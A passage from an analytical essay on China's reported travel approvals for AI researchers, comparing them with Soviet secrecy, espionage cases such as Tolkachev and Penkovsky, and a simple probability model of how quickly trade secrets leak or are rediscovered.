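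These policies changed the behaviour of people who had broken no rule. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that colleagues hesitate even to give talks at Chinese universities. A professor at another American university said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. The pandemic made things worse, and in late 2025 the number of daily flights between China and the United States was still below 30 percent of its pre-pandemic level.

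The various barriers affect different people:

| Barrier | Imposed by | People most affected | Evidence of an effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa limits and hiring fees | United States | Students and early-career researchers | Fairly good; fewer of them go to America |
| Espionage investigations | United States | Academics of Chinese heritage | Fairly good; surveys and interviews |
| Sanctions | United States | Listed companies and institutions | The NeurIPS dispute; wider effect unclear |
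| Visa refusals for IJCAI | Germany | Academics | One organiser's account |
| Boycott of NeurIPS 2026 | China | Academics who need promotion | Interviews; no attendance figures yet |
| Travel advice and approval | China | Leading staff at private companies | Little so far |

American export rules on chips also limit how many experiments a Chinese lab can run. If Chinese AI research slows in 2027, a chip shortage could be responsible even if every engineer can travel freely. A Chinese engineer who gets permission to attend a conference may also find that U.S. technology-transfer rules prohibit the researchers they most want to talk to from answering their questions.

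No study appears to have isolated the effect of the 2026 travel controls, and it is probably too early for one. The approvals first became public about six months ago. Citations take years to accumulate, and many papers now being published describe work that began before the restrictions.

An economist could compare staff at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba with AI researchers at Chinese universities, before and after May 2026. Foreign visas affect both groups, so a larger fall in trips abroad among company staff would suggest that the travel approvals mattered. But older travel rules already cover some university researchers, and the NeurIPS boycott affects academics more than companies. There is also no public list of who needs approval, so the study would have to count everyone at DeepSeek as restricted when perhaps only a few dozen are, which would make any real effect look smaller.

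### Why the cost may be small

The best argument that China can withstand these controls is the size of its research community. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* counts more active AI researchers in China than in America, Britain and Europe combined. A young engineer in Beijing can find experts on nearly any published technique without leaving the city. American biochemists had no comparable community at home in 1914, which is why losing German research hurt them so much.

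Chinese companies also learn from each other's reports and from staff who move between them, so an engineer who cannot visit California can still hear how another Chinese lab solved a similar problem. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that researchers everywhere would lose if they stopped exchanging ideas across borders, and points out that DeepSeek and Qwen have changed practices in the West. He is probably right about the world as a whole, but Beijing may regard a loss to American labs as a benefit.

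A large research community helps less when nobody in it has the missing knowledge, such as an American company's unpublished failures, and online access doesn't provide that knowledge. Isolation would therefore do little harm to Chinese research in areas where China's own labs lead or everyone publishes, and more harm where American companies are ahead and don't publish.

Keeping people could also be a gain in itself. Suppose a lab has 100 leading engineers and normally loses five a year to foreign employers. If travel controls stop four of those departures, the lab ends the year with 99 engineers instead of 95. That gain disappears if reduced contact with foreigners makes each engineer about 4 percent less productive. If the lab could not replace anyone who left, it would take a productivity loss of about 19 percent to cancel the gain after five years, because the number of retained engineers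 would grow each year. On these assumptions, retention seems to benefit China on balance, unless the best engineers resent the controls enough to work less.

The assumptions are generous, though. Chinese universities train so many good researchers that the lab could replace many of the people it lost. This supply of talent reduces the harm from isolation, but it also makes it much less valuable to stop any particular engineer from leaving, except for the few whose tacit knowledge a graduate could not quickly replace.

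Travel approval also comes too late to prevent much of the usual loss of talent. Most of the researchers in the Paulson sample who stayed in America had gone there to study, and university students in China don't need a ministry's permission to apply abroad. More of them now stay in China because it has better universities, well-funded companies and interesting work. If travel controls make those jobs less attractive to researchers in America who might otherwise return, as Yang Zhilin did, China could lose more people than it keeps by stopping a few from leaving.

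## Chinese and Soviet controls compared

China reportedly requires selected AI staff and some of their relatives to get approval to travel, while the Soviet Union restricted travel for nearly everyone. Historians have studied the Soviet methods in detail since the archives opened in the 1990s, so the Soviet case is the best available test of how long a state can use force to keep knowledge from leaving.

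### The Soviet system

Soviet citizens needed permission to go abroad, whatever their job. Under Stalin almost nobody could emigrate. Later governments let some people leave, mainly to join relatives or as members of certain ethnic minorities, but often refused applicants whose work had involved secrets.

Many nuclear weapons scientists lived in closed cities that did not appear on Soviet maps. Siddiqi (2021) argues in *Atomized urbanism* that these cities copied the physical isolation and deliberately obscure language of the forced-labour camps. According to the American Nuclear Museum, camp prisoners built Chelyabinsk-65 in the Urals, and military officials ran it instead of the usual local party committee.

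Every Soviet state institute, office and factory had a secrecy office, later called the first department. It handled classified papers and answered to the secret police, who vetted employees and investigated breaches, as Harrison explains in *Secret Leviathan*. The censorship agency, Glavlit, checked almost everything before publication or broadcast. By one estimate it had at least 70,000 staff in the 1960s, whereas the Russian Empire had 46 censors in 1917.

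Glavlit, the Soviet censorship agency, even concealed itself. Harrison searched the text of 600,000 Russian books and found that the agency's name almost disappeared from them between the late 1930s and the late 1980s.

The Soviet system also had serious failures. Adolf Tolkachev, a radar engineer in Moscow, passed military aircraft secrets to the CIA for years before his arrest in 1985. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) reports that American military officials said his information had saved them up to five years of research and development. Leonid Vladimirov, a science journalist, defected to Britain in 1966 and later described Glavlit's work in a British magazine.

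Soviet books continued to omit Glavlit for about 15 years after Vladimirov's article, so the agency stayed hidden from the Soviet public even though any interested foreigner could read about it. Many of the successes on Harrison's list, such as hiding the famine of 1933 and the mass killings of 1937 and 1938, also consisted largely of keeping facts from the Soviet public. China needs to hide a training method from engineers at foreign companies and has little reason to hide it from the Chinese public. Tolkachev's case suggests that Soviet secrecy was less reliable against foreign specialists.

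### The channels compared

| Channel | Soviet control | Chinese control | What China has that the Soviet Union lacked | What China lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emigration | Closed to nearly everyone | Open to most; exit bans and reported approvals for some | Digital border records; well-paid jobs at home | A closed border |
| Short trips | Permission for every traveller | Reported approval for selected AI staff | Phone, payment and travel data | Isolation from foreign training and contacts |
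| Publication | Censor reads the text first | Secrecy review where state secrets are involved; otherwise mostly the company's choice | Fast deletion of posts on Chinese websites | State ownership of the labs and a censor for every paper |
| Copying of files | Few copiers; a record for each secret document | Company security; special rules for state secrets | Automatic logs of who opened what | The slowness of paper |
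| Company sales | No private companies to sell | Export licences and security reviews | Chinese investors who can make founders rich | State ownership |
| Spying | Secret police, vetting, closed sites | State security ministry, vetting for secrecy posts | Cameras and online surveillance | Labs that foreign hackers cannot reach |

China's biggest advantage over the Soviet Union is that it can restrict travel selectively. Chinese border officers check each passport against a national database, so they can stop one engineer and let everyone else through. The Soviet state relied on paper files and kept nearly everyone in, though it also had political reasons for doing so. But selective control works only if officials know whom to stop. China's reported travel list cannot include people whose importance nobody has noticed yet, whereas Soviet restrictions applied to unknown graduates as well as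 famous physicists.

Short trips were a weak point even in the Soviet system. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, gave the United States and Britain valuable information on Soviet missiles in the early 1960s. Royden notes that all the substantive meetings with him took place in the West, while he was travelling with Soviet delegations. His superiors had evidently considered him safe to send. The people an organisation most wants to send abroad are often those who know the most, and a background check cannot reveal a decision someone has kept private.

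Chinese engineers are also not isolated from foreigners as Soviet engineers were. Tolkachev approached Americans in Moscow seven times over 14 months before a CIA officer reached him by telephone. The agency had held back largely because the KGB, the Soviet secret police, often sent false volunteers to expose American officers, and the resulting suspicion helped protect real secrets. A Chinese engineer who wants to take know-how to a foreign AI company may have studied with some of its staff, and can answer a recruiter's email.

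Soviet censors reviewed physicists' articles before they were printed. A Chinese lab that holds no state secrets can post a paper online the day it is finished, and some labs also post the model weights. Chinese censors can quickly delete a post from a Chinese website, but they look mainly for political content and cannot delete a paper from a foreign server. Even Glavlit, the Soviet censorship agency, had trouble deciding which science was secret. Siddiqi (2021) describes a boundary between secret and open knowledge that kept shifting as officials issued new orders to hold it in place. AI research would probably move that boundary much faster.

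Soviet officials made copying difficult. In the early 1950s the engineer Vladimir Fridkin built a photocopier at the Institute of Crystallography, where colleagues often asked him to copy articles from foreign journals. When the KGB found out, it ordered staff to dismantle the machine. A typist with carbon paper could make only three or four legible copies at a time. Some workplaces later acquired copiers, and in 1970 Glavlit ordered checks on their use, as Siddiqi (2023) notes in *The materiality of secrets*.

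Soviet offices also recorded every movement of a secret document. Those records were secret too, so they needed further records. *Secrecy and State Capacity* (Harrison 2017) reports that at least a third of the paperwork in the Lithuanian KGB's archive for 1954 to 1982 existed to track secret paperwork. *Accounting for Secrets* (Harrison 2013) likens these procedures to a tax on government transactions. The procedures did not stop Tolkachev from photographing thousands of documents from a classified library. He admitted that he had no professional need for most of them, according to *America's Soviet Sweetheart*.

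A Chinese lab's computers can keep similar records automatically and at little cost. But a log mainly helps to find a culprit afterwards, and a file takes seconds to copy. In an indictment, American prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI systems over roughly a year. He allegedly pasted their contents into a notes app first, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The logs in China also belong to private companies, whereas a Soviet first department answered to the secret police. A start-up that catches an employee copying code may prefer to deal with it quietly to avoid alarming investors.

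Soviet founders had no companies to sell, because the state and cooperative sector accounted for 99 percent of national income by 1937, according to official figures. China has private companies, so it has to review deals one at a time. But its founders can also become rich without a foreign buyer, as Manus's fundraising after its separation from Meta suggests.

China is probably better than the Soviet Union was at catching a spy who has to meet someone. Tolkachev lived about 400 metres from the American embassy, and his CIA contact called him from public telephones and left instructions in a dirty workman's mitten near his home. In Beijing today, cameras and phone records would make this much riskier. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012, although American investigators disagreed over whether a traitor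 or a compromised communications system had exposed them.

A hacker, however, can steal secrets without meeting anyone. Papers in a Moscow safe could not be stolen remotely, but an AI lab's code sits on networked computers, and many of its engineers need access to it every day. There is no well-known case of a foreign intelligence service stealing know-how from a leading Chinese AI lab. Both the thief and the victim would have reasons to keep such a theft quiet, so the lack of a well-known case is weak evidence that none has happened.

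### A simple model of leaks

Suppose 200 people know a secret and each independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in any year. The chance that one person keeps quiet for a year is 0.99, so the chance that all 200 do is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 87 percent.

For N people, a yearly chance p and a period of t years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t). Some examples:

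| People who know | Yearly chance per person | At least one leak in one year | At least one leak in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 33% | 86% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 4% | 18% |

Cutting each person's chance to a fifth therefore delays the likely leak by a few years but does not prevent it. That delay is a poor result for a weapon that an air force will fly for 30 years, but it may be all the lab needs for an AI training method that will be out of date in 18 months.

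Telling fewer people a secret helps even more, and Soviet officials took this very far. In 1948 the interior ministry refused to tell the finance ministry how many prisoners and guards its camps had, even though the finance ministry was preparing the camps' budget. An AI lab would find it hard to restrict information this way, because the people who choose the data, write the code and run the chips have to solve problems together.

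In the model, people leak independently of each other, which may be badly wrong. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody considers leaking, but in the tenth a shared grievance gives each of the 200 people a 10 percent chance of doing so. Each person's average risk is still 1 percent a year. The chance of a leak in any given year falls from 87 percent to about 10 percent, but in the bad year about 20 people leak. A policy that angers a whole team at once, such as a sudden restriction on their families, could cause such a year. The simple model's estimate of the danger would then be too high in calm years, and a lab could lose more in a bad year than the model predicts.

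The 1 percent figure is only an illustration. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses a similar model to test conspiracy theories such as a faked moon landing. It estimates leak rates from three real scandals, ranging from about 4 to 245 leaks a year per million people involved. At the highest rate, a group of 200 would have about a 5 percent chance of a leak in one year and 22 percent over five.

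Those rates are probably too low for an AI lab. To be cautious, Grimes counted far more people than probably knew each secret, including all 30,000 staff of America's National Security Agency for its internet surveillance. The scandals also involved leaks that exposed wrongdoing to the public, whereas an engineer can leak a training method simply by changing jobs.

Grimes's formula also understates the risk when leaks are common, because it treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks. With 200 people at 1 percent each, the average is two, but the formula uses 0.87 and gives a 58 percent chance of a leak instead of 87 percent. The error hardly matters at the very low rates Grimes estimated. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), uses the same yearly figure.

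### Why one leak may not be enough

The model also treats every leak as the loss of the whole secret. That is reasonable for a scandal, which one document can expose, but not for know-how spread across a team. Suppose a training method has ten essential parts and each leak reveals one at random. Because later leaks often repeat earlier ones, a competitor would need about 29 leaks on average to collect all ten. At two leaks a year, this would take almost 15 years.

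A good engineer might need only three of the ten parts to work out the rest, and learning that an idea had failed could save months without revealing any part of the method. How much a leak matters therefore depends on how much the recipient already knows. A leading American lab would need far fewer hints than a university group.

Even with a complete description of a technology, engineers may still have a lot of work to do to reproduce it. *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) discusses whether the first Soviet atomic bomb was a copy of the American one, and cites the historian Michael Gordin, who found that Soviet washers, solder and epoxies differed from American ones. Soviet engineers had to measure the properties of their own materials even in the few cases where they had full American details.

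AI has a rough equivalent. A recipe that a Chinese lab has tuned for Huawei chips may run badly on Nvidia's until somebody adjusts it. But the adjustment might take a skilled team weeks, while a bomb programme had to build factories.

### Rediscovery

A secret also loses its value if somebody else finds it independently. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a method of encryption that needs no shared secret key. GCHQ kept the method secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same one in 1977, and it became one of the foundations of internet security.

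AI labs can rediscover each other's methods much faster. OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model to reason through problems. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, along with its training method. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek may have had some help, since OpenAI also suspected it of distilling OpenAI's models. A company can hardly sell a model without revealing how good it is, so competitors could also see from o1's results that the approach worked and was worth pursuing.

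If foreign labs together have a 50 percent chance each year of independently finding a Chinese lab's method, then even without leaks, the Chinese lab has only a 50 percent chance of still being alone with the method after one year and 25 percent after two. Including the above model's 33 percent yearly chance of a leak lowers these figures to about 34 and 11 percent. Perfect secrecy would therefore help, but the method would probably still not be exclusive after two years.

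Researchers are most likely to rediscover ideas that many people are already looking for, such as a more efficient way to handle long documents. They are less likely to rediscover a detailed data mixture that a lab reached through hundreds of experiments, although a competitor may find a different mixture that works as well.

China's private labs create a difficulty that the Soviet state did not have. If one Chinese lab keeps a method secret and another discovers and publishes it, the first lab's precautions have achieved little. Soviet officials could order every institute working on a problem to keep quiet. To get the same result, Chinese officials would have to classify the method or use export controls, and they would first have to learn that both labs had it.

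### Why restricted researchers might cooperate

How likely someone is to leak depends partly on why they keep quiet. A Chinese AI researcher might keep quiet out of patriotism or fear, for the money, or because they think the restrictions are reasonable. No public survey of the people under travel restrictions appears to exist, and no named researcher has explained their attitude in detail, so the evidence about motives is indirect.

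Patriotism in Chinese AI does not always lead people to favour secrecy. Liang Wenfeng told 36Kr in 2024 that China should contribute to technology instead of always benefiting from other countries' inventions. He also said that being copied gives engineers a sense of achievement. Someone with these views might refuse a job offer from California and still want to publish everything.

Money is a stronger motive in China than it was in the Soviet Union. Tolkachev earned about 350 roubles a month, including a 40 percent secrecy bonus, when the Soviet average was around 120. He received the bonus whether or not he kept the secrets. An engineer with shares in a Chinese start-up has a more direct reason to be careful, because a leak could reduce the value of those shares. But the engineer, unlike Tolkachev, can also attract large offers from foreign companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,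 said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

Fear probably matters too, though some people still told reporters anonymously about the travel approvals. None of them is known to have revealed technical secrets.

Fear can also make people protect themselves instead of the secret. In 1947 Stalin sharply increased the penalties for careless leaks. The existence of each labour camp was secret, so camp commandants could no longer legally tell a supplier, the railway or the bank where their camp was. They wrote worried letters to their superiors, who passed the problem to committees. Harrison found that none of the proposed solutions was adopted and that officials eventually returned to informal workarounds. The new rules on handling secret papers were themselves top secret, so officials cleared only for "secret" papers could not read the rules they had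 to follow. A frightened AI engineer might similarly refuse to discuss harmless subjects without becoming better at recognising dangerous ones.

Consent to travel limits is clearest in formal secrecy posts, where people accept the limits with the job and can claim some compensation. The travel approvals reported at private companies appear to come without such terms, though some researchers may still agree with the policy. Others may leave China early in their careers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA. A survey of restricted staff would miss those who refused consent by leaving before any official asked for it.

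### Whether Soviet secrecy depended on consent

Tolkachev is a good example of secrecy failing for lack of consent. Coercion meant to make the Soviet state safer created a motive for betraying it that lasted four decades. He had a respected job, a high salary and an apartment comfortable by Moscow standards. But the state had executed his wife's mother in 1938 and sent her father to a labour camp for many years. Tolkachev told at least one CIA officer that this was a key reason for working against the regime.

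China's reported family rule is far milder than the Soviet controls, and needing permission for a holiday is unlikely to lead many people to spy. But it has a similar weakness, because it gives researchers both a reason to come home and a personal reason to resent the officials who imposed it.

The KGB could not easily see such resentment. In 1972 its officers in the Lithuanian city of Panevėžys held 128 pieces of compromising information on 79 people in senior positions. Only three of the pieces concerned current suspicious behaviour, and most of the rest concerned relatives, childhood circumstances or events at least 20 years earlier. This method might have flagged Tolkachev as a risk because of his wife's parents, but it would also have flagged many loyal people with similar families. Chinese officials have far more data on what people do and write, but a careful person can avoid revealing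 a grievance in either.

The example of the first Soviet bomb designers suggests that secrecy works well when scientists cooperate willingly. The designers were loyal to the regime, deeply suspicious of the West and did not want to lose the arms race, so they had their own reasons to be careful. Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues describe them as the grassroots of Soviet nuclear secrecy.

People who rejected the Soviet system did not necessarily reveal its secrets, since a person can oppose a government and still think it wrong or dangerous to give away a weapon design. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, became one of the state's most famous critics. In 1975 the authorities refused to let him travel to Oslo to collect the Nobel Peace Prize because, they said, he knew state secrets. Even so, he continued to refuse to discuss his classified work.

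Coercion also seems to have worked when the state combined it with privilege. Residents of Ozersk, formerly Chelyabinsk-65, lived behind a guarded perimeter but avoided the worst food shortages and had better housing and public services than most Soviet citizens, according to the magazine Geographical. Nuclear waste exploded at the city's Mayak plant in 1957, and the government did not admit it until 1989, although the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev had written about the accident in 1976. The state also hid its military spending so well that, according to Harrison, even Mikhail Gorbachev could not find out the true figure. Harrison concludes that the Soviet state had few leaks in its whole history.

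That record may make Soviet secrecy look more effective than it was, because it omits spies who were never caught, and foreign governments often knew things they did not publish. But thousands of people had access to Soviet secrets, many of them had good reasons to dislike the regime, and most appear to have kept quiet. The state therefore did not need most people's consent to keep them silent. Consent mattered more in the rare case of someone with wide access, a strong grievance and the patience to find a buyer.

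The Soviet combination of coercion and privilege would be hard to reproduce in Chinese AI. Secret facilities in the Soviet Union got scarce supplies that other workplaces could not, so managers elsewhere pressed the KGB for security clearances to deal with those facilities. In Lithuania, demand for clearances regularly exceeded what the KGB would grant. A leading AI engineer in Hangzhou already has a high salary and can buy almost anything, so being put on the travel list mainly means losing the freedom to travel.
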